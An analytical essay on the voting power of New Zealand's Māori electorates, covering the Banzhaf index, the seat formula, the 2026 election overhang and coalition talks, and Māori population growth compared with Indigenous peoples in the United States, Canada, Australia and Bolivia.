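| Seats (A, B, C) | Winning coalitions | Index (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 48, 47, 5 | AB, AC, BC, ABC | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 50, 45, 5 | AB, AC, ABC | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| 51, 44, 5 | A, AB, AC, ABC | 1, 0, 0 |

When party A has 48 of 100 seats, party B has 47 and party C has five, any two of them can form a majority, so C's five seats are worth as much as B's 47. If A reaches 51, C has no power, even though its own support has not changed. A small party's power therefore depends on the balance between its larger rivals, which it can do little to influence.

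Banzhaf himself was concerned with weighted voting in American local government. In the 1960s the six members of the board of Nassau County, New York, had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and 58 made a majority. Any two of the three largest members could reach 58, but one of them could not, even with the votes of the three smallest. The member with 21 votes, 18 per cent of the total, could therefore never change an outcome.

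The index treats every coalition as equally likely, but real parties are more willing to join some coalitions than others. Suppose C will never work with B. In the parliament of 48, 47 and 5, the coalitions BC and ABC disappear, C's index falls from a third to a quarter, and A's rises to a half. C loses leverage for the same reason a captured bloc of voters does. A party founded to represent an indigenous minority may have good reasons to rule out one side, as Te Pāti Māori has often done in New Zealand, but its leverage then depends on the other side needing its seats.

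## New Zealand's Māori electorates

Since 1868 New Zealand has elected some members of parliament from separate Māori electorates, and those members have occasionally determined who governed. A reserved seat guarantees a group representation in the legislature, but not that anyone will need its member's vote. Swing voters may have no member of their own, yet every candidate in a close race has a reason to bargain with them. Reserved seats can even reduce a group's swing vote, because voters who move to a separate roll can no longer vote in other local contests, including those they might have decided.

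### Four seats until 1996

Parliament kept the number of Māori seats at four for well over a century. In that time the Māori population fell to about 42,000 in the 1890s and then grew roughly tenfold, and the number of general seats reached 95 by 1993. Other voters had a secret ballot from 1870, but Māori voters did not get one until 1938, and they voted on a different day until 1951.

Te Ara, the government's online encyclopedia, describes how such rules could decide a seat. At the 1928 election, Eruera Tirikātene and Tūiti Makitānara each received 198 votes in Southern Māori. Tirikātene, his family and many of his relatives were away working on a wheat harvest and did not vote, because voters could post their ballots in general electorates but not in Māori ones. The returning officer, a Pākehā, gave his casting vote to Makitānara.

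Four members in a House of about eighty could rarely change a result alone. Those with influence usually gained it by rising within a governing party. Āpirana Ngata, who held Eastern Māori from 1905 to 1943, became minister of native affairs in 1928 and used the post to develop Māori land for farming. But he depended on his colleagues' support, and he resigned in 1934 after a commission of inquiry criticised how his department spent money.

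### Rātana, Labour and two narrow majorities

Tirikātene won Southern Māori at a by-election in 1932. He was the first MP from the Rātana movement, a church and political movement that the healer Tahupōtiki Wiremu Rātana had founded after the First World War. The movement supported the Labour Party, and in 1936 Rātana brought gifts to the new Labour prime minister, Michael Joseph Savage. According to Te Ara, the gifts included a potato and a kūmara (sweet potato), representing the land Māori had lost, and a pin representing the movement's 40,000 members. They also included a broken watch that had belonged to an ancestor of Rātana's who supported the government in the New Zealand wars and ended up too poor to have it mended. By 1943 Labour held all four Māori seats, and it kept them all until 1993.

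The Māori seats twice gave Labour its majority. In 1946 Labour won 42 seats to National's 38, but each party won 38 of the general seats. In 1957 Labour won 41 seats to National's 39, although National won more of the general seats, 39 to 37. If National had taken one Māori seat that year, the House would have divided evenly.

By that arithmetic, Māori voters could hardly have been more pivotal. They were also close to a captured vote in Frymer's sense. National had little prospect of winning any of the four seats, and a Māori member who brought down Labour would have put National in office, which few of his own voters wanted. Labour therefore did not have to compete for their votes, but it was not indifferent to them, and its prime minister, Peter Fraser, took the Māori affairs portfolio himself after the 1946 election. During the 1970s more Māori began to question the value of the alliance,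 and in 1980 Matiu Rata, who had been Labour's minister of Māori affairs, left to found a separate party, Mana Motuhake. It contested four elections without winning a seat.

### Choosing a roll

Until 1975 the law assigned people to a roll by ancestry. Those of more than half Māori descent belonged on the Māori roll, those of exactly half could choose, and everyone else belonged on the general roll. A Labour government then let anyone of Māori descent choose either roll. Its law would also have made the number of Māori seats depend on how many people chose the Māori roll, but National won the next election and restored the fixed number of four before that part took effect. The number of seats therefore stayed at four for nearly twenty years, no matter how many Māori joined the Māori roll.

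In 1986 the Royal Commission on the Electoral System recommended abolishing the Māori seats and replacing British-style elections with mixed-member proportional voting (MMP). Under MMP, each person has one vote for a local candidate and one for a party, and the party votes decide how many seats each party gets. The commissioners thought that separate seats had allowed the main parties to neglect Māori, because most MPs did not answer to anyone on the Māori roll and the four members who held Māori seats were too few to make the others pay attention. Under MMP, a Māori voter's party vote would count as much as anyone else's, wherever the voter lived, so every party would have a reason to compete for it. The commissioners also wanted to exempt parties that mainly represented Māori from the minimum share of the vote needed to enter Parliament.

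Many Māori wanted to keep the seats, and Parliament kept them in the Electoral Act 1993. It left out the exemption for Māori parties but revived the 1975 idea that the number of seats should depend on how many Māori chose the Māori roll. Voters approved MMP in a referendum the same year.

### How the number of seats follows the roll

The 1993 formula has two steps. The first estimates how many people the Māori electorates represent, including children and adults who have not enrolled. Let D be the number of people of Māori descent at the census, m the number of voters on the Māori roll, and g the number of voters of Māori descent on the general roll. The Māori electoral population is

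M = D × m/(m + g).

The second step divides M by the size of a general electorate. The law fixes the number of general electorates in the South Island at 16, so that size, Q, is the island's general electoral population (everyone there not counted in M) divided by 16. The number of Māori electorates is M/Q, rounded to the nearest whole number.

The Representation Commission last drew the electorate boundaries in 2025. The Spinoff's *How many Māori seats should there be in parliament?* (2026) gives Q as 70,037 people and the average Māori electorate as 74,367. Seven electorates of that size contain about 520,600 people. Dividing that total by Q gives 7.43, which rounds down to seven.

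According to the public broadcaster RNZ, 331,576 of the 604,188 enrolled voters of Māori descent (54.9 per cent) were on the Māori roll at the 2026 election. The 2023 census counted 978,246 people of Māori descent. On these figures, M is about 537,000 and M/Q is 7.67, which rounds up to eight seats. The Māori roll had about 7,000 more voters than an eighth seat requires, which supports the claim by Rawiri Waititi, co-leader of Te Pāti Māori (the Māori Party), that Māori already qualify for one. Each further seat would require roughly 43,000 voters to switch to the Māori roll, or somewhat fewer, because Q also falls when Māori in the South Island leave the general roll.

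The eighth seat may not be created for years, because the government has introduced a bill that would delay the next boundary review until 2032 and hold reviews every two parliamentary terms after that. The government says the change follows from replacing the five-yearly census with annual data from official records. Waititi calls the delay "the Crown dragging its feet", and the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties wants the number of Māori electorates adjusted before every election.

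An extra Māori electorate would not by itself give any party more members. Parliament normally has 120 seats, and a new electorate replaces one of the seats that parties fill from their candidate lists. The number of Māori electorates can change the balance between parties only if a party wins more of them than the number of seats its party vote would earn.

### From one party to another

The formula gave Māori five electorates when MMP began in 1996, six in 1999 and seven in 2002. Voters in these seats have become much less loyal to any one party. *Party affiliations of Māori MPs, 1890–2023* (Sullivan, 2012) lists Labour as holding Northern Māori from 1938 to 1993. Its successor, Te Tai Tokerau, passed from New Zealand First to Mauri Pacific, Labour, the Māori Party, Mana and Labour again before Te Pāti Māori won it in 2023.

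New Zealand First began the change. Its leader, Winston Peters, of the Ngātiwai and Ngāpuhi tribes, had been a National minister until National's leadership dismissed him. In 1996 his new party won 17 of the 120 seats in Parliament, including all five Māori seats, while National won 44 and Labour 37. Peters could give National a majority of one or put Labour in office with the help of a third party, the Alliance. He had spent the campaign attacking the National government, but he returned it to power.

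The five Māori electorates had supplied nearly a third of the seats that gave Peters the balance of power, but their voters could not control how he used them. The coalition broke up in 1998. Four of the five Māori members left the party, and three of them founded Mauri Pacific, which did not survive the next election, according to Te Ara's *National, New Zealand First, Māori and Mana parties*. Labour won every Māori seat in 1999. New Zealand First stopped contesting the Māori seats because it now favoured abolishing them.

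The Māori Party grew out of a dispute with Labour over the Foreshore and Seabed Act, under which the Crown took ownership of land that Māori had been about to claim in court. In 2004 Tariana Turia, a Labour minister, refused to support the Act and resigned from the party and Parliament. She won her seat back at a by-election and became co-leader of the new party, which won four Māori electorates in 2005 and five in 2008.

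After the 2008 election, the Māori Party agreed to support a National government in return for policy concessions and two ministers outside cabinet. National had 58 of the 122 seats and needed 62. Either the Māori Party or the right-wing ACT Party, with five seats each, could take it to 63, so John Key, the prime minister, did not strictly need the Māori Party. But its votes gave him a way to pass laws that ACT opposed, and it could offer them one bill at a time. This was a stronger position than Māori members had held under Labour in 1957, when the majority depended on them but they had no other party to turn to.

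But many of the party's voters disliked National, and the party's seats fell to three in 2011, two in 2014 and none in 2017, when Labour won all seven. Te Pāti Māori returned in 2020 with two members and has since firmly opposed National. In 2023 it won six of the seven Māori electorates. NZ Herald reported that a recount in Tāmaki Makaurau raised its margin from four votes to 42. Labour still received the most party votes in every Māori electorate, so many people had already split their two votes. National, ACT and New Zealand First won 68 of the 123 seats and governed without needing another party.

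### The overhang of 2026

A party qualifies for a share of Parliament's 120 seats if it wins 5 per cent of the party vote or at least one electorate. The Electoral Commission then divides the seats among qualifying parties in proportion to their party votes. Each party's local winners fill its share first, and people from its list fill the rest. If a party wins more electorates than its share of seats, it keeps them all and Parliament grows by the extra seats, called an overhang.

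Suppose voters in a Māori electorate give their party votes to Labour. If they also elect the Labour candidate, she takes one of the seats Labour won through the party vote, and Labour brings in one fewer person from its list. If they elect the Te Pāti Māori candidate instead, Labour still has the same number of seats, and Te Pāti Māori has one that it did not win through the party vote. In August 2026 Te Pāti Māori asked its supporters to vote this way, giving their local vote to its candidates and their party vote to an ally such as Labour or the Greens. Debbie Ngarewa-Packer, one of its co-leaders, told Te Ao Māori News that the plan was risky and that some loyal voters resented it.

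Lara Greaves, a political scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, warned in The Spinoff's *How the Māori seats could hold the key to this election* (2026) that people look down on anyone who seems to be "playing the system", especially when Māori seats are involved. She thought that if overhang seats decided which side governed, there would be a reasonable argument about the government's legitimacy.

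The right soon had a similar campaign. Harry Mowbray, a businessman and political donor, paid for advertising that urged centre-right voters to vote for National's local candidates and give their party votes to ACT or New Zealand First.

The election was held on 7 November, and the Electoral Commission declared the official result on 27 November. Labour narrowly beat National on the party vote, 29.88 per cent to 28.35. Te Ao Māori News lists the seats as National 40, Labour 36, Greens 17, ACT 13, New Zealand First 12, Opportunity 7 and Te Pāti Māori 5. Opportunity, a centrist party, had never been in Parliament before. The total of 130 seats included an overhang of ten. Te Pāti Māori's party vote had earned it one of its five seats, so it accounted for four of the overhang seats and National for the other six. The outgoing coalition of National, ACT and New Zealand First had 65 seats, one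 short of the 66 needed for a majority.

Holding the party votes fixed, the next table recalculates the result with and without each overhang.

| Overhang included | Seats | Majority | National, ACT, NZ First | Labour, Greens, Te Pāti Māori | The same three with Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (the actual result) | 130 | 66 | 65 | 58 | 65 |
| National's six only | 126 | 64 | **65** | 54 | 61 |
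| Te Pāti Māori's four only | 124 | 63 | 59 | 58 | **65** |
| Neither | 120 | 61 | 59 | 54 | **61** |

Bold marks a majority. Without Te Pāti Māori's four extra seats, the coalition's 65 would have been enough to govern. All four were needed to deny it a majority, because if Labour had won one of Te Pāti Māori's five electorates, Parliament would have had 129 members and 65 would have been a majority.

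Vote splitting mattered as well as the five local victories. In 2023 Te Pāti Māori's party vote earned it four of its six seats. If it had earned four again in 2026, at the expense of Labour and the Greens, its overhang would have been one seat and the coalition would have had a majority, with 65 of 127 seats.

National's overhang had the opposite effect. Without it, Opportunity could have given a majority to Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori, whether or not Te Pāti Māori had an overhang of its own. Ngarewa-Packer says her party's strategy prompted the right to organise. If the right's campaign produced most of National's six extra seats, Te Pāti Māori may have helped to prevent the government it wanted as well as the one it opposed. National might have had a large overhang anyway, since it won many local seats on a low party vote, and there is no good estimate of how many votes the campaign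 changed.

### Turnout in the Māori electorates

Turnout among enrolled voters in the Māori electorates was 72.9 per cent in 2026, the highest since MMP began. RNZ gives the earlier rates as 58.2 per cent in 2011, 69.1 in 2020 and 68.0 in 2023. Between 2020 and 2026, national turnout fell from 82.2 per cent to 77.2 while turnout in the Māori electorates rose, narrowing the gap from 13 points to about four.

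Some of this improvement may come from how the rate is measured. Parliament had stopped people from enrolling on election day, and those who missed the new deadline and never enrolled do not count as non-voters. Hūhana Lyndon, a Green MP who stood in Te Tai Tokerau, called the change a significant barrier for Māori and young people. She said more than 14,000 eligible people in the electorate had not voted.

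Ngarewa-Packer described Māori turnout as a major reason the coalition fell short. The rise in turnout since 2023 amounts to about 16,000 votes on a roll of this size, while one of the 120 seats requires roughly 24,000 party votes. Because the coalition was only one seat short, those votes could have made the difference, but the case that the overhang did so is much clearer. The growth of the Māori roll contributed less than its size suggests. The roll gained more than 40,000 voters in three years, but the number of Māori enrolled on either roll rose by only 37,176, and anyone who moved from the general roll already had a party vote of equal weight.

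### Blocking a government and choosing one

A party's Banzhaf index in the new Parliament is based on how many combinations of the other six parties it turns from losing to winning. There are 64 such combinations, including the empty one. Te Pāti Māori and Opportunity each make the difference in four, New Zealand First in 12, ACT in 14, the Greens in 18, Labour in 30 and National in 34.

| Parties already together | Seats | With Te Pāti Māori | With Opportunity |
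|---|---|---|---|
| National, ACT, NZ First | 65 | 70 | 72 |
| Labour, Greens, NZ First | 65 | 70 | 72 |
| Labour, ACT, NZ First | 61 | 66 | 68 |
| National, Greens, Opportunity | 64 | 69 | already included |
| National, Greens, Te Pāti Māori | 62 | already included | 69 |

The two small parties have equal power under the index, but National pursued only Opportunity. Christopher Luxon, the prime minister, had repeatedly promised during the campaign not to work with that party. He abandoned the promise straight after the official count (Oliver 2026, *Kingmaker or spoiler?*) and met Opportunity's leader, Qiulae Wong, two days later. Ngarewa-Packer did not expect to hear from anybody.

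Te Pāti Māori's extra seats had blocked a government by depriving the coalition of a majority. "We have stopped them in their tracks," Ngarewa-Packer said. A party can choose a government when it is able to put either of two rivals in office, as Peters could in 1996. It can block one just by holding enough seats, but to get something in return it must be able to offer to stop blocking, and the other side must believe the offer. Te Pāti Māori could have made such an offer without joining the coalition. If its five members had abstained on confidence votes, the coalition would have won them by 65 to 60 even if every other member had opposed it. But the party had campaigned on removing that government, and its voters had punished an earlier deal with National. The coalition then turned to Opportunity, which gained the bargaining power.

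Opportunity had less choice than Peters had had. With Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori it would reach 65 seats, also one short of a majority, so it could either help return the coalition to office or leave the country without a majority government. New Zealand First was the only smaller party that could form a majority with either side. It could stay with National and ACT and add Opportunity, or govern with Labour, the Greens and either Te Pāti Māori or Opportunity.

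### The iwi chairs' proposal

In an open letter to Winston Peters published on 1 December, the National Iwi Chairs Forum, which represents 94 tribal organisations, asked New Zealand First to open formal talks with Labour. The Straits Times' *New Zealand centre-left parties urged to assess alternative path to power* put a coalition of Labour, New Zealand First, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori at 70 seats. Without Te Pāti Māori it would have had 65, so the party could have bargained as a necessary member of the government.

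The Forum mainly wanted to keep ACT out of government. The Forum counted 170 laws and policies affecting Māori that the outgoing government had undone. The letter, quoted in Te Ao Māori News' *Iwi chairs urge NZ First to open talks with Labour* (2026), warned that another term with ACT could undermine settlements of historical claims and lead to needless lawsuits. The Forum's spokesman, Tukoroirangi Morgan, had been one of New Zealand First's five Māori members in 1996. He was now seeking help from Peters, who had campaigned earlier in the year to abolish the Māori seats.

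The appeal made little progress. Labour and New Zealand First had each ruled out working with the other before the election. Willie Jackson, a senior Māori member of Labour, urged his party to "open the conversation", but after a three-hour meeting Labour's leader, Chris Hipkins, said the party's position had not changed. Peters committed to a centre-right government the same afternoon. *Iwi leaders think Winston Peters should go left. Who thinks they're right?* (Liam Rātana, 2026) collected views on the idea. Te Ururoa Flavell, who led the Māori Party when it supported National, doubted that anything practical would come of it, because New Zealand First was in open conflict with both Labour and Te Pāti Māori. Morgan still thought talks would happen, but said that if Wong stayed with the right, the iwi chairs would have to lobby her.

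His fallback is ordinary influence, which does not depend directly on the Māori seats. The tribes have money and organisation, and Morgan points to a Māori economy of $130 billion. But the overhang made a newcomer's seven votes necessary, and she may be more willing than ACT to listen to the chairs.

Recounts could close even this opening. On 2 December National's losing candidates requested them in Wairarapa and Hamilton East, where Reuters' *New Zealand National seeks recounts in two electorates* gives Labour's margins as 81 and 173 votes. Because National already had more electorates than its party vote had earned, winning another would add a member to Parliament. The coalition would then have a majority, with 66 of 131 seats, and neither Te Pāti Māori's overhang nor Opportunity's support would matter. That outcome is unlikely, because the largest change a recount has produced under MMP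 is 38 votes, according to Farrar (2026) in *Recounts in Wairarapa and Hamilton East*.

By 4 December, neither recount had a reported result and the parties had not announced a government. *Winston Peters says 'experience does matter'* (interest.co.nz, 2026) reported that Opportunity and New Zealand First had not yet met. *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations* (Madeleine Chapman, 2026) observed that several of the parties' policies and firm demands contradict one another. The talks also matter for the Māori electorates because ACT has promised to seek a referendum on them as part of any coalition deal.

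### Whether to keep separate seats

Peters argues that "a separate franchise based on race" is no longer justified. ACT holds that citizens should have the same political rights regardless of ancestry. Opponents of the seats point out that Māori no longer need them to enter Parliament. Peters himself has won general electorates, parties place Māori candidates high on their lists, and about a quarter of the members elected in 2023 were Māori, well above the Māori share of the population.

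Supporters reject the description of the seats as racial because they see Māori as a people whose own political standing the Crown recognised in the Treaty of Waitangi, its 1840 agreement with Māori chiefs. Ngarewa-Packer called the 2026 turnout "rangatiratanga at the ballot box", using a word that means both chiefly authority and self-determination. Because of this political standing, many supporters think the majority should not decide whether the seats continue. The formula already lets Māori decide, because the number of seats would fall to zero if they all chose the general roll.

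They also argue that Māori members need voters of their own. A party can drop a disobedient member from its list, but a member with a Māori electorate can appeal to the people who elected her. Turia's career is good evidence for this. When she broke with Labour in 2004, she could ask her electorate to re-elect her in a by-election, which a list member could not have done.

The way electorates are drawn does not appear to give Māori votes extra weight, since the average Māori electorate has about 6 per cent more people than a South Island one. The South Island also has a guaranteed number of seats, and Parliament keeps this fair by using the island's quota to set the number of seats elsewhere. Opponents can reply that it is acceptable to divide voters by geography but not by descent, so the dispute again depends on whether Māori are a race or a people. The overhang raises a separate complaint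 about vote weight, but that complaint applies at least as much to National's six extra seats.

The Royal Commission's case for abolishing the seats is harder for their supporters to dismiss because it started from Māori interests. The commissioners expected parties to compete for Māori party votes, and they have proved partly right. But they also proposed exempting Māori parties from the minimum vote. Parliament never adopted that exemption, and Te Pāti Māori has never reached the 5 per cent minimum. Winning Māori electorates has exempted it instead. Abolishing the seats under the present rules would probably have kept the party out of Parliament, while under the Commission's full plan its 2023 party vote would have given it four members.

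Other critics think neither reform would give Māori enough. Megzhu Foon, of Asians Supporting Tino Rangatiratanga, told Rātana that a colonial system gives minor parties power over elections out of proportion to their support. She wants a new constitution that entrenches the Treaty, and she sees coalition bargaining as a distraction from that goal.

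## Population recovery and what it adds

The Spinoff reported that Rawiri Waititi expects Māori to qualify for nine or ten electorates by 2032 because the Māori population is growing. Whether a growing population also brings more influence depends on which of four quantities is rising: a people's absolute number, its share of the whole population (its demographic weight), its share of eligible voters, or its share of votes cast. The share of eligible voters leaves out children and anyone else who isn't allowed to vote, and the share of votes cast also leaves out eligible people who don't vote. Elections depend on the share of votes cast, which can stay flat for years while the population grows.

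### Decline and recovery

Perhaps 100,000 Māori lived in New Zealand when James Cook arrived in 1769. The colonial government's first count, in 1857–58, found about 56,000. Settlers then numbered about 59,000, so Māori had just become a minority. Introduced diseases caused most of the decline, which war and the loss of land made worse. The Māori population was lowest in 1896, at about 42,000, compared with some 703,000 settlers.

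Between those two counts, the number of Māori fell by a quarter, but their share of the population fell from 49 per cent to under 6. If their number had stayed at 56,000, their share would still have fallen to about 7 per cent. Immigration and the settlers' large families therefore caused almost all of the decline in the Māori share.

The starting point for Native Americans is much less certain. Estimates of the population north of Mexico before Europeans arrived range from about 1 million to 18 million. In 1900, US census takers counted about 237,000 Native Americans.

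| | Low point | Weight then | Recent figure | Weight now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Māori | 42,000 (1896) | 5.7% | 887,493 (2023) | 17.8% |
| Native Americans, no other race given | 237,000 (1900) | 0.3% | 3.7 million (2020) | 1.1% |
| Native Americans, alone or with another race | – | – | 9.7 million (2020) | 2.9% |
| Indigenous peoples in Canada | 106,000, without Métis (1911) | 1.5% | 1.8 million (2021) | 5% |
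| Indigenous Australians | 70,000–80,000 (1920s) | just over 1% | 984,000 (2021) | 3.8% |

The Māori figure for 2023 comes from Stats NZ's *2023 Census national data*. Of these peoples, only Māori have regained a large enough share of the population to matter routinely in national elections.

### Births and changes of identity

A population can also grow because more people say they belong to it, and its measured size depends on how belonging is defined. At the 2023 census, 17.8 per cent of people gave Māori as an ethnic group they belonged to, while 19.6 per cent reported Māori descent. The descent share had been 15.8 per cent in 2013 and 18.5 per cent in 2018, according to Scoop's *2023 Census Māori Descent Key Findings*. Births cannot explain such a large rise between 2013 and 2018. It happened partly because many households failed to return the 2018 census and Stats NZ filled the gaps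 from other official records.

In ordinary years, births explain most Māori population growth. Stats NZ's *Māori Population Estimates* put the increase in the year to June 2021 at 20,900. Births minus deaths accounted for 13,150 of that, and the rest came from migration and changes in how people identified themselves. The next year's edition put the increase at 17,200, with 13,500 from births minus deaths.

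Stats NZ expects a similar pattern in future. In its median projection, reproduced in Figure.NZ's *Estimated and projected Māori population in New Zealand*, the Māori population grows by 392,300, from 911,200 in 2023 to 1,303,500 in 2048. The yearly components in Figure.NZ's *Estimated and projected population changes for Māori people in New Zealand* add up to 315,700 more births than deaths and a net loss of 37,500 people through migration. The remaining 114,000 or so, 29 per cent of the gain, must come from more people starting to identify as Māori than stopping.

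Changes in how people identify account for much more of the growth in the United States, where census takers usually decided a person's race until people began to state their own in 1960. Between 1970 and 1980 the number of American Indians rose by 72 per cent, from about 790,000 to 1.36 million. Even very fast natural growth of 2.5 per cent a year would have added only 28 per cent. At least three-fifths of the increase must therefore have come from people who newly identified as American Indian or whom the previous census had missed.

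The number of people who gave American Indian or Alaska Native as at least one of their races rose from 5.2 million in 2010 to 9.7 million in 2020. Population growth of 2 per cent a year would explain about a quarter of that increase. The Census Bureau redesigned the question for 2020, recorded more of what people wrote in and listed Maya and Aztec among its examples, which probably brought in many people of Latin American descent. Many people also change their answers between censuses. Carolyn Liebler and colleagues matched individuals' answers from 2000 and 2010 and found that about as many people had left the category as had joined it.

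Australia's count of Indigenous people rose by 25 per cent between 2016 and 2021, and the Australian Bureau of Statistics attributed less than half of the rise to births, deaths and migration. The number of people identifying as Métis in Canada tripled between 1996 and 2021.

An adult who newly identifies as Indigenous on the census could already vote, so the change adds no votes to the electorate. It affects an election result only if that person also starts voting with the group, though in New Zealand it can also affect the number of Māori electorates.

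### Growing without gaining weight

A people's share of the population rises only if its share of the country's growth is larger. New Zealand's population grew by 43,500 in the year to March 2026, according to 1News' *NZ's population estimates revealed* (2026). Māori had to account for about 7,600 of that growth to remain 17.5 per cent of the population. The Māori population grew by about 10,700 in 2025, which would raise its share by roughly 0.05 percentage points.

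Net immigration that year was only 24,300. The Otago Daily Times article *New Zealand population likely to reach 6m people by 2040* reports that Stats NZ assumes a long-run average of 42,000. If immigration rose to that level and births and deaths stayed the same, the country would grow by 61,200 people a year. The Māori population would then have to grow by 10,700 a year, the same as its growth in 2025, just to keep its share of the population.

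Between 2001 and 2006, the Māori population rose from 585,700 to 626,000, according to yearly estimates in Figure.NZ's *Estimated Māori population in New Zealand*, but its share of the national population fell from 15.1 to 14.9 per cent. Over the same five years, the Asian share rose from 7 to 9.7 per cent, in figures from Research New Zealand.

Forecasters have pushed back the date when they expect Māori to reach a fifth of the population. An older official study, *Future Demographic Trends for Māori*, expected them to come close by 2038, and The Straits Times was still giving that date in November 2026. Stats NZ's *More People Identifying With Māori Ethnicity* now gives a date of about 2048. That projection depends heavily on the 114,000 people whom Stats NZ expects the Māori population to gain through changes of identification. Without them, Māori would make up about 18.3 per cent of the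 population in 2048, and roughly two-thirds of the projected rise in their share would disappear.

Immigration also reduces the European majority's share of the population. Indian Weekender's *Asian Communities Projected to Make Up One-Third of New Zealand's Population* reports that this share is projected to fall from 67 per cent in 2023 to about 52 per cent in 2048, though ethnic groups overlap because people can name more than one. A less dominant majority might make Māori votes more valuable, but other groups would also be competing for politicians' attention, and newcomers may have no strong view on the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi.

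### From people to votes

Half of Māori are younger than 28, while the median age for the whole country is 38, according to 1News' *Māori ethnic population nears million* (2025). A young population has fewer voters than its size suggests. A child born in 2026 will not turn 18 until 2044, while an adult immigrant with permanent residence can vote in New Zealand after a year. Copies of an AI system would not have to wait 18 years if they were allowed to vote.

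People born in the mid-2000s are only now joining the rolls. RNZ's *Māori ethnic population nears one million* (2025) puts Māori births at about 17,000 a year. If births were about as high in the mid-2000s, about 51,000 Māori turned 18 between the 2023 and 2026 elections. Almost 5,000 Māori die each year, so the net gain over three years would be about 36,000 adults, close to the rolls' growth of about 37,000.

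The step from population to votes takes two corrections. Let s be a people's share of the population, a the proportion of its members who are adults and t its turnout, and let A and T be the same proportions for the whole country. Its share of votes cast is then

s × (a/A) × (t/T).

About 66 per cent of Māori are 18 or over, compared with about 78 per cent of all New Zealanders. The Māori figure is calculated from the age groups in Figure.NZ's *Estimated Māori population in New Zealand* (2026). The table uses 2026 turnout rates of 72.9 per cent in the Māori electorates and 77.2 per cent overall. For 2038, it uses the median projection of 1,138,000 Māori in a population of about 6 million, and assumes that Māori births rise slowly from 17,000 to 19,000 a year.

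| | 2026 | 2038 |
|---|---|---|
| Māori share of the population | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| Māori who are adults | 66% | 71.5% |
| All New Zealanders who are adults | 78% | 80% |
| Māori share of adults | 14.8% | 17.0% |
| Māori share of votes cast | 14.0% | 16.0% |

The Māori share of votes grows faster than the Māori share of the population, because children already counted in the population reach voting age. Apart from immigrants, everyone who will be a Māori voter in 2038 is at least five or six years old now. Two more percentage points of the party vote would equal about two and a half of Parliament's 120 seats if they all went to one party, but they would be split between parties.

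Enrolment records allow a check, though they count people by descent, which gives a larger population. In 2023, 70.3 per cent of enrolled voters of Māori descent voted, according to *There are more Māori on the Māori roll than ever* (Liam Rātana, 2026). Combined with the totals in the Electoral Commission's *2023 General Election Voter turnout statistics*, that count puts people of Māori descent at 15.4 per cent of enrolled voters and 13.9 per cent of those who voted. They were 19.6 per cent of the population, so a younger population, gaps in enrolment and lower turnout together reduced their share by more than a quarter.

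Turnout can change much faster than population. If the turnout gap between the Māori electorates and the country as a whole had been the same in 2026 as in 2023, the Māori share of votes in the table would have been 12.9 per cent instead of 14.0. The change in that gap from one election to the next made about half as much difference as twelve years of population growth and ageing would, although the new enrolment deadline may explain some of the change. If the 2023 gap returned, Māori would cast only 14.8 per cent of votes in 2038.

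The gap may narrow as the Māori population ages. In 2023, 69 per cent of enrolled New Zealanders in their late twenties voted, compared with 85 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Stats NZ expects the number of Māori aged 65 and over to rise from 75,000 in 2025 to around 180,000 in 2048. Māori abroad may add a few more votes. The Māori electorates had 11,511 overseas voters in July 2026, two-thirds more than at the 2023 election, and none of them count in the resident population.

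National shares also don't show where people live. In 2018 Māori made up 54 per cent of Gisborne's population but only 9 per cent of Otago's, and Te Ao Māori News reported a projection that these shares would reach 69 and 12 per cent by 2043. Where a people is already a majority, further growth can give it firm control of a local council, but adds less to its influence over who wins the local seat in Parliament, which it may already be able to decide.

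### Bolivia's test

Bolivia's Indigenous majority gained the vote after 1952, but numbers alone did not soon produce an Indigenous government. The 1950 census had classed about 63 per cent of the population as Indigenous, and a literacy test kept most of them from voting until a revolution led by the Nationalist Revolutionary Movement (MNR) brought in universal suffrage. The number of people voting rose from about 126,000 in 1951 to well over 900,000 in 1956. Bolivians did not elect an Indigenous president until December 2005, when Evo Morales, an Aymara leader of the coca growers' unions, won with 54 per cent of the vote.

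The army is one reason for the delay, since it held power for most of 1964 to 1982. But elections before and after military rule did not produce an Indigenous government either. The MNR gave peasants land and organised them into unions that depended on the party. It addressed them as *campesinos*, or peasants, and discouraged them from acting politically as Aymara or Quechua. The generals later made their own pact with the same unions. A movement that asserted Indigenous identity grew in the 1970s and helped found an independent peasant confederation in 1979. But when elections resumed, most Indigenous voters backed parties led by non-Indigenous people, and the small parties the movement inspired won only a few per cent of the vote.

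The changes after that had causes other than population growth. A 1994 law created elected municipal governments across the countryside, which gave union leaders a chance to win office and gain experience. The coca growers and other peasant unions formed their own party, which became the Movement toward Socialism (MAS). Protests over water in 2000 and natural gas in 2003 discredited the established parties. Morales also attracted many voters who did not consider themselves Indigenous.

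The share of Bolivians who called themselves Indigenous fell sharply after Evo Morales took office. In *Shifting Indigenous Identity in Bolivia*, the anthropologist Bjork-James (2026) puts it at 64 per cent in the 2001 census, 40.6 per cent in 2012 and 37.8 per cent in 2024. The 2001 question covered only people aged 15 and over, so the comparable 2024 figure is 42 per cent. He also found that the share of Bolivians with neither an Indigenous identity nor an Indigenous language rose from three in ten in 2001 to 53 per cent in 2024.

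Bjork-James at first doubted the 2012 result. The press was arguing over the lack of a "mestizo" (mixed) option on the form, so some people may have used their answer to make a political point. In a survey the same year, 72 per cent of respondents had also said they belonged to an Indigenous people. But by 2023 the share in that survey series had fallen too, to 54 per cent, and he now thinks the change is real and lasting.

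Indigenous identification fell most in the cities. Every highland city had a clear Indigenous majority in 2001, but by 2024 El Alto was the only large one where Indigenous people were still the biggest group. Migration from the countryside cannot explain most of this decline. According to Bolivia's statistics institute, INE (2025), the urban share of the population rose by about five percentage points between 2001 and 2012, while Indigenous identification fell by 23 points. Many people who already lived in cities must have changed their answer, or had children who answered differently.

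MAS still won after Indigenous identification fell. Morales took 61 per cent of the vote in 2014, two years after a census in which only about two-fifths of Bolivians had identified as Indigenous. The party lost power after it split in a fight for control between Morales and his successor, Luis Arce. When the courts barred Morales from running in 2025, he told his supporters to spoil their ballots. Nearly a fifth of the ballots in the August first round were invalid, and the official MAS candidate won about 3 per cent. Rodrigo Paz, a centrist senator, won the October runoff with about 55 per cent, helped by strong support in highland areas that had voted for MAS.

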